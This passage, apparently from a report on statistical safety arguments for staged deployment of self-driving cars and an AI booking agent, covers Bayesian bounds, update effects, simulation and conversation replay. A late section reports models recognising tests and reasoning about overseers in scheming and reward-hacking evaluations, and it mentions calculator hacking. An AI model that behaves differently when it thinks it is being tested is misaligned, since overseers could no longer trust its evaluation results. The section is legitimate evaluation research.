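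A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. In one example, a factory has made vehicles at a constant rate for five years without a mishap, and the horizon is 7.2 years. If production doubles, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. If it quadruples, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes about three years without a mishap to return to its earlier length.

The horizon falls less when the fleet expands in smaller steps. Bishop and colleagues consider a vehicle for a closed site such as a mine, with five in use for two years. At that fleet size, a k of 5 would give a horizon of ten years. Adding ten vehicles a month cuts the horizon to about 10 months. If the operator adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it never falls below about 15 months. A manager who needs a year to investigate a problem or withdraw the vehicles would have enough time only with the slower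 expansion.

#### One harm ends the argument

A single harm proves that the harm is possible, so the simplest version of the method can no longer support any forecast above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result by arguing that when a supposedly faultless product fails, its owners usually take it out of service and look for the fault, and the old safety argument no longer applies.

Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on but not later, because even an acceptable car will eventually have an accident. They say their method suits the early deployment of cars on public roads, and perhaps the whole working life of vehicles on closed sites.

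The method also assumes that tasks are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that if assessors doubt this and have only weak prior evidence, further successes can eventually reduce their worst-case confidence. This can happen because a long run of successes could also come from a system that is not quite reliable enough but whose successes tend to follow one another.

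### A Bayesian reply to RAND

Prior confidence can also reduce the exposure needed to show that a harm rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock used no prior evidence when they calculated that self-driving cars need 275 million miles without a death to match human drivers at 95% confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculation for a developer who tried to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. The developer needs 69 million miles without a death if it is 90% confident of having succeeded, and 476 million if it is 10% confident.

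Their worst case has only two possibilities. Either the cars just meet the developer's goal g, or they are just over the limit L. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, the miles needed for 95% confidence are approximately

n = [ln 19 + ln((1 − θ)/θ)] / (L − g).

With θ at 50%, the second logarithm is zero and the required distance is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. With θ at 95%, the required distance is zero, because the developer already has the required confidence before any driving. In this example, the prior therefore matters more than any amount of test driving a developer could realistically do. The 90% prior justifies less driving only if an outsider has good reason to accept it.

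The same formula applies to the booking agent. If the company is 90% confident beforehand that the agent is ten times safer than its limit, 83,000 clean tasks are enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. The first two stages already exceed that number. If the company is only 10% confident beforehand, it would need 571,000 clean tasks.

### Koopman's objections

In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects bootstrapping from exposure because using a clean start to justify more driving puts other road users at undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to phased releases as proof that a software update is safe. He proposes bootstrapping from the developer's safety case instead.

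Cars twice as deadly as human drivers have about an 80% chance of covering 10 million miles without a death. If the operator takes that record as proof of safety and sends out a hundred times as many cars, pedestrians who never agreed to be tested on bear the risk. Koopman (2021) told an audience of engineers that a developer can "brute force the first few 'nines'" of reliability, but not all of them.

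Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority, in the presentation *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles. The robotaxi companies had driven about 5 million each in the city. He compared claiming success at that point to receiving a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon. Waymo has since reached 271 million miles, and its record on deaths is still inconclusive.

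#### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers will have to release cars before they have strong statistical evidence that large-scale use is safe, because only large-scale use can provide that evidence. Developers should therefore have good reason to expect acceptable safety, admit that the uncertainty is wide, and commit to reducing it quickly after release.

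The approach, called positive trust balance, has four parts. The developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practical. It follows established engineering practice, including for the conventional software around the machine learning. After release, it monitors operations and corrects the causes of near misses without waiting for crashes. It also maintains a safety culture in which nobody accepts poor initial quality on the grounds that a later update will fix it.

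Koopman and Wagner give an example of why testing leaves so much uncertainty. A developer simulates 10 billion miles, using data from 100 million recorded miles, and checks the results in 10 million miles of road tests. A dangerous situation that arises once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recorded data and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road tests. If there are 100 such situations, a car meets one of them every million miles on average. The simulation may omit many of these situations despite covering 10 billion miles.

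Monitoring after release lets a developer check the safety case against field experience. Suppose the travel company's safety case claims that the confirmation check stops at least 99% of the unrequested cancellations the agent attempts. The company can count how many get through and, if more than 1% do, correct the check before expanding, even if nobody has yet lost a trip. If the claim holds, the company has a reason to expand besides the absence of serious harm so far.

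But positive trust balance doesn't specify how large the next stage should be. Koopman and Wagner say that even a small pilot needs a decision that the system is safe enough for that scale, but they don't give a threshold. A company under commercial pressure could claim a reasonable expectation of safety and a strong commitment to feedback for almost any expansion.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

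The two sides disagree less than Koopman's criticism suggests. Bishop and colleagues cite his work on continuing safety assurance and present their calculation as a way to quantify such arguments. They also concede that confidence in operation far beyond what anyone has observed must come mostly from earlier evidence. In their table, a 95% chance of no harm over a hundred times the past exposure requires 95% prior confidence. Koopman and Wagner concede that a developer cannot resolve the uncertainty before release. In both approaches, the case for a large expansion depends mainly on the design, the testing and the organisation behind the system.

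Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support a high P. A developer may have made a series of similar products by the same process, all of which proved free of faults. Or the developer may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch, and use that to estimate the chance that none remain. They acknowledge that few organisations have such data, and that even a long clean history can't prove an old product faultless. A travel company with its first AI booking agent has no such series of products.

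According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities rely on evidence of good development practice and do not ask for statistical evidence that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach seems the better model for an exposure gate, because the tests can reveal a mistaken belief in the quality of the design.

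Conservative Bayesian inference uses the worst case for everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it takes the assessor's prior confidence, P, as given. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, so they would presumably have supplied a very high P, and 24 successful flights would not have lowered it.

To reduce this danger, the travel company can calculate the P that its plan requires and ask people outside the project whether the evidence justifies it. For a 95% chance of a clean third stage of 1 million tasks, P has to be 93%. If the reviewers will accept only 82%, the next stage should be no more than another 110,000 tasks. If they think there is at most a 50% chance that the harm is impossible, the limit is about 22,000.

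## What earlier exposure is worth after the system or its use changes

The booking agent's 110,000 clean tasks are evidence about one version of the agent, serving one group of customers. Suppose the supplier of the agent's language model releases a newer model, and the travel company wants to switch to it before the third stage. The new version of the agent has no record yet, so the company has to decide how much the old tasks still count as evidence.

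### Why a change weakens the record

An upper bound on the harm rate applies to future tasks only if the rate stays the same. A new model can change how the agent handles every request, including those it used to get right. Expanding to a new country changes what customers ask the agent to do, even though the agent itself stays the same.

Improving one part of a system can make the whole system more dangerous. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a simulated car's driving software in steps and paired each version with the same safety monitor, which braked when it detected an imminent collision. On a road with extra vehicles, a later version crashed 26% less often than an earlier one when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it. The monitor prevented 75% of the earlier version's crashes but only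 60% of the later version's, because a larger share of the later version's crashes were of kinds it could not prevent.

Without the monitor, both versions crashed at least once every two kilometres on average. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Similarly, a newer model in the booking agent might attempt fewer wrong cancellations but describe them more persuasively, so that customers confirm more of them.

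### Three ways to count old exposure

The company can start again and collect 300,000 clean tasks with the new version. The international safety standard IEC 61508 similarly accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) suggest in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this is too strict, because small changes can badly damage reliability but rarely do.

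The company can instead carry over the whole record and collect only the missing 190,000 tasks. This treats the new model as if it were the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) reject both starting again, which wastes evidence, and carrying everything over, which can create false confidence, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*.

The third approach carries over part of the record. The company states how confident it is that the change has not made the agent worse, gives its reasons, and uses that confidence to calculate how much the old tasks should count. Such arguments have a long history for mechanical equipment, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) caution in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that they are harder to make for software.

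### What confidence in improvement is worth

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference to this problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They return to the car developer with 90% prior confidence, which needed to drive 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident of matching human drivers. The developer has driven those miles and then updates the software.

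If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it can make the same claim for the new version without more driving. If the developer is 99% confident, the new version needs 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, the new version needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. This is because the old version had a strong prior of its own, while the case for the new one depends on the weaker claim that it is no worse.

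For the booking agent, let θ be the company's prior confidence that the old version met its goal g of one serious harm per million tasks, and φ its confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. L is the limit of one per 100,000. The worst case consistent with these beliefs has three possibilities:

- Both versions just meet the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both are just over the limit, with probability 1 − θ.
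- The old version was almost perfect and the new one is just over the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

After a clean tasks with the old version and b with the new, the company's confidence that the new version meets the limit is approximately

C = (θ + φ − 1)e^(−g(a + b)) / [(θ + φ − 1)e^(−g(a + b)) + (1 − θ)e^(−L(a + b)) + (1 − φ)e^(−Lb)].

With θ at 90% and 110,000 clean tasks from the old version, the new version needs the following exposure to reach 95% confidence.

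| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean tasks needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 3,500 |
| 95% | 81,000 |
| 90% | 140,000 |
| 80% | 217,000 |

If the company ignores the old record and is 90% confident that the new version itself meets the goal, it needs 83,000 clean tasks. Using the old record with 95% confidence in improvement requires only slightly fewer. If the company can defend both beliefs, it can combine them using the formula that Salako and colleagues derive for this case, which reduces the requirement to about 57,000.

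#### When a longer record backfires

At 95% confidence in improvement, the formula requires about 56,000 new tasks after 300,000 clean old ones, but 123,000 after 1 million. The requirement rises because a very long clean record suggests that the old version was even safer than its goal, while the company has said only that the new version is probably no worse. The worst case therefore puts increasing weight on an almost perfect old version and a bad replacement.

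Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) show in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that this effect disappears if the company can support a stronger belief, that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. This belief could be reasonable if the only change is an additional, independent check that blocks suspicious cancellations. It is harder to defend for a replacement model, even if newer models are usually better, because this one could be unusually bad or the old one unusually good.

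Under the stronger belief, more clean exposure with the old version always helps, but only up to a limit. If the company is 95% confident in the improvement, a long enough record with the old version brings its confidence in the new version close to 95%, but never above it, before the new version handles any bookings.

#### A change of setting

The 2026 paper applies the method to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. Dangerous combinations of conditions make up 14% of driving situations in winter and 9% in summer, which the paper uses to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. With that confidence, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The formula of Salako and colleagues gives about 160 for the same inputs, so it takes six to eight winter situations to replace one summer situation. This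 ratio depends on the assumed beliefs and does not carry over to other systems.

### Where the confidence comes from

Salako and colleagues suggest deciding how much to doubt that a change is an improvement by looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. Few companies can know this for rare harms, because detecting even a doubling of the booking agent's rate of serious harm after an update would take millions of tasks on each version.

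A team can learn about common errors more quickly by giving the old and new versions of a system the same requests. *SAGE* (2026) describes a check based on this method for AI agents that revise their own skills. The check accepts a revision only if the paired results show an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose the travel company replays 10,000 past requests in a test system. The new model corrects 60 of the old one's errors and makes 40 errors on requests the old one had handled correctly. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 3% of the time, so the new model is probably better on average. But the 40 new errors show that it also fails in new places. If none of the 100 differences involves a lost trip, the comparison gives little direct evidence about serious harm, and the 3% figure does not support 97%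 confidence that the new model is no worse on serious harm.

### After a harm and a repair

The system can also change in the middle of a stage, when engineers repair a fault that caused harm. Littlewood and Wright wrote *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) in response to this problem at a nuclear plant. The plant's owner wanted 99% confidence that the reactor shutdown software would fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which required about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure.

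If the software failed, engineers would have to remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure, although it seems cautious because it also gives no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright calculate that the repaired software should complete 5,635 further demands without failing if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, and 2,033 if it came on the last demand of the test.

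These figures come from a rule based on an upper bound. Littlewood and Wright prefer a rule based on a forecast, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. It requires the same initial test, but each failure makes the next test longer. Even if the software fails on the last demand of the initial test, the repaired version must complete 4,627 more.

The table applies each rule to the booking agent, starting from a test of 300,000 clean tasks. The forecast rule requires a 95% chance of no serious harm in the next 15,800 tasks, which also gives an initial test of 300,000 tasks. The last column assumes the repair has no effect.

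| Rule after one harm | Further clean tasks if the harm occurred at task 50,000 | If it occurred at task 200,000 | Chance that an agent at the limit passes within two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same test | 300,000 | 300,000 | 9.7% |
| Upper bound | 424,000 | 274,000 | 7.6% |
| Forecast | 558,000 | 408,000 | 5.7% |

The forecast rule seems the best of the three for serious harms because it keeps the risk of a false pass closest to the original 5%. Its total with one harm, 608,000 tasks, is also close to the 583,000 that Wald's sequential test requires.

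None of these rules counts the repair as an improvement. Littlewood and Wright defend this because software faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, so the one engineers removed may have contributed almost nothing to the total failure rate. They also admit that their rules are not cautious enough if a repair introduces a worse fault. Repairs can also fail, as when Waymo's cars entered a closed construction area after a recall for similar failures. If the travel company repairs the agent by retraining its model, it should treat the result as a new version.

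### Requests the agent has not met

A clean record provides little direct evidence about requests unlike any the agent has handled. If s kinds of request have each appeared exactly once in n tasks, the chance that the next request is of an unseen kind is about s/n. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing.

If we remove one task at random from the record, the chance that no other task is of its kind is s/n, because s of the n tasks are the only ones of their kind. The next task is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its kind is new to the record is about s/n.

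Suppose the company sorts its 100,000 second-stage tasks by type of trip, change requested and fare rules, and finds 400 kinds that appeared only once. The chance that the next task is of an unseen kind is about 400/100,000, or 0.4%. In a third stage of 1 million tasks, about 4,000 would be of kinds that did not appear in the second stage.

If 0.4% of requests are of unfamiliar kinds, the agent could exceed the limit of one serious harm per 100,000 requests by causing serious harm on more than one in 400 of them (0.00001/0.004), even if it never did so on familiar kinds. The company could pass unfamiliar requests to a person until it has tested how the agent handles them.

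The estimate depends on how finely the company divides requests into kinds. If requests that differed only in their dates counted as different kinds, almost every request would be unfamiliar. The company should therefore treat two requests as different kinds only if the difference could affect whether the agent makes a serious mistake.

The estimate describes what customers ask for, so it remains useful after the model changes if customers keep making the same kinds of request. It does not apply to a new country, where the company can check what share of the first few thousand requests match kinds it already knows.

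### When new versions arrive before the gate is full

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and began releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026, so its version number advanced about once every six weeks. A travel company need not adopt every version, but if it did and started a new record each time, each record would cover only about six weeks.

| Tasks per week | Time to collect 300,000 | Upper bound after six clean weeks |
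|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 weeks | 5 per 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 weeks | 1 per 100,000 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 weeks | 0.25 per 100,000 |

At 10,000 tasks a week, the company would go through five newer models in the time the model under test needs to complete the number of tasks the gate requires. More traffic would shorten that time, but not the delay before harms are discovered. If serious harms come to light two months after a booking, the company replaces each model before it knows whether any of that model's tasks caused one.

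Evidence from earlier exposure also becomes harder to apply with each update. If the company is 95% confident that each update makes the agent no worse, and the risks are independent, it can be only 77% confident that none of five updates made the agent worse. If it is 99% confident in each update, the combined figure is 95%.

The company would usually do better to keep one model for the whole gate, skipping the releases in between, if the supplier continues to offer that model. This delays improvements, and an urgent security fix may still force a change. For frequent errors, it is practical to start testing again after each change. If the agent gets one date in 1,000 wrong, it would make about ten such errors in a week of 10,000 tasks.

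## Counting simulated and synthetic exposure

A simulator can supply tasks much faster than customers do. The travel company could run 300,000 simulated bookings overnight, long before the supplier releases its next model. Each simulated booking should count towards the gate according to what it can reveal, which varies too much for a fixed conversion rate between simulated and real tasks.

Suppose 0.2% of requests are to cancel half of a return ticket. The 110,000 real tasks so far would then include about 220 such requests. A simulation can consist entirely of these requests, so for this one hazard a realistic simulated task provides as much exposure as 500 average real tasks. But if the simulator uses a fixed copy of the airline's ticketing system, no number of simulated tasks will show what the agent does when the real system changes.

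### How often a situation arises and how often it goes wrong

The overall harm rate is a sum over kinds of situation,

rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …,

where f is the share of tasks that involve a situation and p is the chance that the agent causes a serious harm in it. Simulation can estimate p, because the company can run the same situation thousands of times. It cannot reveal f, because whoever builds the simulation decides how often each situation appears. The company has to get f from field data, but this takes far less exposure than measuring harm, since it only has to count requests. The 220 half-return cancellations are enough to estimate their share to within about 13%.

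| Request | Share of tasks, from the field | Chance of serious harm, from simulation | Serious harms per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel half of a return ticket | 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Rebook after the airline cancels a flight | 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 98.8% | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |

In this example, the agent causes 0.5 serious harms per 100,000 tasks, half the company's limit. In a month of storms, rebookings might rise from 1% of tasks to 10%. The rate would then be about 2.3 per 100,000, more than twice the limit, even though neither the agent nor the simulation results have changed.

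### Oversampling dangerous cases

Estimating the rate of a rare harm by plain simulation takes many runs. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√x after x harms, so reducing it to 10% requires observing 100 harms. If the harm occurs once in a million tasks, observing 100 takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous cases more often than they really occur and then giving each one less weight. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulation. After n runs, the estimated harm rate is

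(1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in harm and 0 otherwise. If the simulation makes a case 1,000 times as common as it really is, each harm in that case counts as a thousandth of a harm.

Suppose all dangerous failures come from one kind of request, which makes up one task in 10,000, and the agent fails on 1% of these requests. The overall failure rate is then one per million tasks. If the company simulates only these requests, about 10,000 runs produce 100 failures. Multiplying the simulated failure rate by 1/10,000, the share of real tasks that are of this kind, gives an estimate of one per million with an error of 10%. Ordinary deployment would need about 100 million tasks to estimate the rate as precisely.

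The accuracy of the calculation depends on the weights. If the dangerous request really makes up one task in 2,000, the true rate is five per million, but the company will still report one per million with an error of 10%. More runs would shrink the reported error but leave the estimate at a fifth of the true rate.

The simulation must also include, at least occasionally, every case in which harm is possible. Suppose ordinary requests also cause serious harm, once in 100,000 tasks, so that the true overall rate is 11 per million. The company uses 1,000 of its 10,000 runs for ordinary requests. There is a 99% chance that none of these runs fails, in which case the company reports about one per million. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single ordinary failure adds about 1,000 per million to the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct on average but almost always far too low.

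#### Testing cars in hostile traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to self-driving cars. They built simulated traffic from recordings of human driving. They then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, while the other cars drove normally. Crashes are so rare that the network learned nothing from ordinary training, so they trained it only on moments when a crash was possible, which removed more than 99% of the time steps.

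In the basic experiment, a simulated self-driving car covered 400 metres of two-lane highway at a time. In normal traffic it crashed about once in 6 million drives, and estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million drives. In the hostile traffic it crashed about once in 310 drives, and the same precision took 91,000 drives on average. Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of drives needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights, which adds variation to the estimate.

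Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic that its software treated as real. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They estimated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each track.

These savings are relative to a slower simulation. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because it has the same expected value as one from their simulated normal traffic. If that traffic differs from real traffic, the faster method has the same error as the slower one. The simulation also mainly covers road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and omits conditions such as weather.

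Even within the simulation, a mistake in the method can go unnoticed. When the network learned from data collected under its own changing strategy, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues detected the error because they had also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic. A developer who uses importance sampling to avoid such a long run would not have that check.

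#### Newer vehicle studies

Tests that look for danger in unusual situations can also miss ordinary failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind the Nature paper, proposes that an independent tester run two tests. One resembles a driving exam, with set situations from routine to dangerous. The other uses importance sampling to estimate how often the car would crash in normal traffic.

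The realism of simulated crashes is a separate problem. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticizes how existing simulations model human behavior, vehicle motion, and the frequency of each kind of scene. It proposes using records of real crashes in similar scenes to guide the simulated drivers. This should make simulated crashes more realistic, but records of human crashes may not contain the situations that only self-driving cars create.

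### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

A company that has some real results can use them to correct its simulation. It simulates each real task again to form a pair, and also simulates many tasks that have no real counterpart. If the simulated errors in the paired tasks are more frequent than in the simulation as a whole, the real sample was probably harder than average, and the company should adjust its estimate downwards. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The estimate is

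real average − β · (simulated average for the paired tasks − simulated average for the others),

where β depends on how closely real and simulated results agree.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the method to robots and cars. With n pairs, k extra simulations and a correlation r between real and simulated results, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

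1 − r² · k/(k + n).

When k is much larger than n, this is close to 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.19, so 19,000 real tasks give as precise an estimate as 100,000 would without simulation. At a correlation of 0.5, the company would still need 75,000 real tasks.

Luo and colleagues estimated the average closest distance between a car and another vehicle at junctions. Using 138 real events, each paired with a simulation, and 781 extra simulations, they got an estimate as precise as one from 807 real events alone. The correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.995, so precision was limited mainly by the number of simulations.

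The method barely helped with a four-legged robot, because the correlation between the robot's real and simulated errors was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict real results from simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used up 50 of the 200 real tests, so the variance was only 6% lower than with all 200 real tests and no simulation.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. It treats each simulated result as a prediction, averages many predictions, and corrects that average by the mean error found in the pairs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this method to estimate how well robots perform. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) also combines real and simulated trials to estimate an average score.

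#### Why this fails before the first real harm

These methods suit common errors, such as wrong dates. If no serious harm has occurred in the real tasks, the real results don't vary, so the company cannot calculate a correlation. For a rare harm, a correlation of 0.9 means roughly that nine in ten real harms also occur in the simulated copy, and the company cannot check this without a few dozen real harms. At the tolerable rate, it would take 3 million tasks to produce 30 serious harms.

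Prediction-powered inference can even make the result look certain. Suppose neither the real tasks nor their simulated copies contain a serious harm. The measured error is zero in every pair, so the usual formula adds no uncertainty for the correction. But the true rate is

simulated rate + rate of real harms the simulation misses − rate of simulated harms that would not really happen.

After 100,000 clean pairs, the upper bound on the middle term is still 3 per 100,000, by the rule of three. The company needs 300,000 clean real tasks to bring that bound down to its limit, the same number it would need without a simulator. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and leaves out the rare extremes that matter most for safety.

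### Forecasting failures from small samples

A developer can learn from a question even when a language model answers it safely. The model's answers vary, so asking the same question many times shows how likely a bad answer is. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the question's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of questions to forecast the highest in a much larger sample.

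Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. They assume that −ln p, where p is the highest elicitation probability among n questions, falls by the same proportion every time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten questions in the sample with the highest elicitation probabilities.

Suppose the elicitation probability p is one in a million for the worst of 100 questions and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 6.1 for the worst of 10,000, which should produce a bad answer about once in 460 attempts. The worst of 100,000 should produce one about once in 60.

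Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

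Forecasts of how often a dangerous question would turn up were better, off by an average factor of six or seven. A question counted as dangerous if the model was likely to reveal a telltale word in the instructions, such as an ingredient, and the forecasts were made from samples in which no question had passed that threshold.

The travel company could use this method to find requests on which its agent is close to a serious mistake. A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten can show that the agent meets a limit of one per 100,000 only if the forecast is far below that limit. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking different things. The sample might not reveal a fault that only a new kind of request can trigger.

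### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a new model on users' conversations with an earlier model instead of inventing test questions. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues kept each conversation up to a user's message, deleted what followed, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted misbehaviour in these replies, then counted it again in real use after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

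For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their replay forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. They compared these with forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the usual tests seven times.

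Replay did less well at predicting rates. Most forecasts across the releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the real rate than assuming the previous model's rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall. It did best where behaviour had changed most. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, when the real rate was 21 times as high.

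To find the source of these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so changes in what users asked could not explain them. The main cause was that the replay ran the model under different conditions from the real product. They estimate that without this difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Field data had given good estimates of how often each situation occurred, but the simulation had misestimated how likely the model was to fail in each one.

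#### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder for an agent that takes actions. The travel company cannot let an untested model cancel live bookings, so it needs a copy of the reservation system that responds as the real one would have. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the tools' responses, and another model then tried to distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

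At first, the model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 12% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulated tools could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. This shows that the sessions looked realistic to one model, but a simulated reservation system could look realistic and still omit the fare rule that causes a lost trip.

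#### Replays by outsiders

Only developers hold recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use public ones instead. It tests WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, according to Williams and colleagues. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. An outside reviewer could use WildChat as a rough check on a developer's claims, but it contains no record of agents changing bookings.

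### Models that recognise tests

A simulated task is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is a test, because the model may behave differently when no real person is affected. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of the model read a finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. In the other two, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, or for reasoning about how its overseers would judge it.

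| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

If the booking agent recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and never causes harm in those, clean tests count only in proportion to 1 − *a*. The same discount applies to clean tasks when the company misses a fraction *a* of the harms. If *a* is 26.8%, 300,000 clean tests count as about 220,000, and if *a* is 99.99%, they count as 30.

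Neither figure measures the true discount. A model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, so 26.8% may be too low. The 99.99% shows what a model can detect when asked, and it may notice far less while working. Recognising a test also may not change the model's behaviour, and a model that thinks the harm is imaginary might even behave worse. Because the discount is so uncertain, a clean record on obvious tests should count for little as exposure.

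Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem, at least for GPT-5.2. Newer models may be better at noticing small differences between a replay and real use. A reservation system with no other customers, or with the same date every day, could reveal to an agent that it is being tested. The company can repeat these measurements for each new model and compare the replay with real traffic.

### When simulated exposure deserves credit

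In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety director at the engineering company Bosch, argues that developers must validate a simulation before using it to justify less testing on the road. The travel company can validate its simulator by recording forecasts before each stage and comparing them with what happens. It should forecast each common error separately, because a simulator can be accurate about misspelt names and wrong about cancellations. Accuracy on common errors is only indirect evidence about serious harms, but if the simulator fails on common errors, the company should not count its results as evidence about rare ones.

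The company should then state how much it discounts the simulated results. Suppose it replays its 110,000 past tasks 27 times each, for 2.97 million runs, and none ends in serious harm. The runs contain no new requests, so they are clustered like tasks from the same customer. If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.1, the design effect is 3.6 and the effective exposure is 825,000 runs. The upper bound is then 0.36 serious harms per 100,000 tasks. If the simulator's past forecasts were too low by up to a factor of 2.5, the company should raise the bound to 0.9, which is still within its limit. With a factor of five, the bound would be 1.8.

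Even the lower of these bounds covers only the hazards in the simulator. The company can't add the 825,000 runs to its count of real tasks, but it can present them to outside reviewers as a reason to start with more confidence in the agent. Suppose the runs raise the reviewers' confidence that the agent causes at most one serious harm per million tasks from 50% to 80%. The number of clean real tasks needed for 95% confidence in that limit then falls from 327,000 to 173,000, by the formula that Zhao and colleagues applied to cars. Ten times as many runs would not lower it further if the reviewers' remaining doubts concern what the simulator leaves out.

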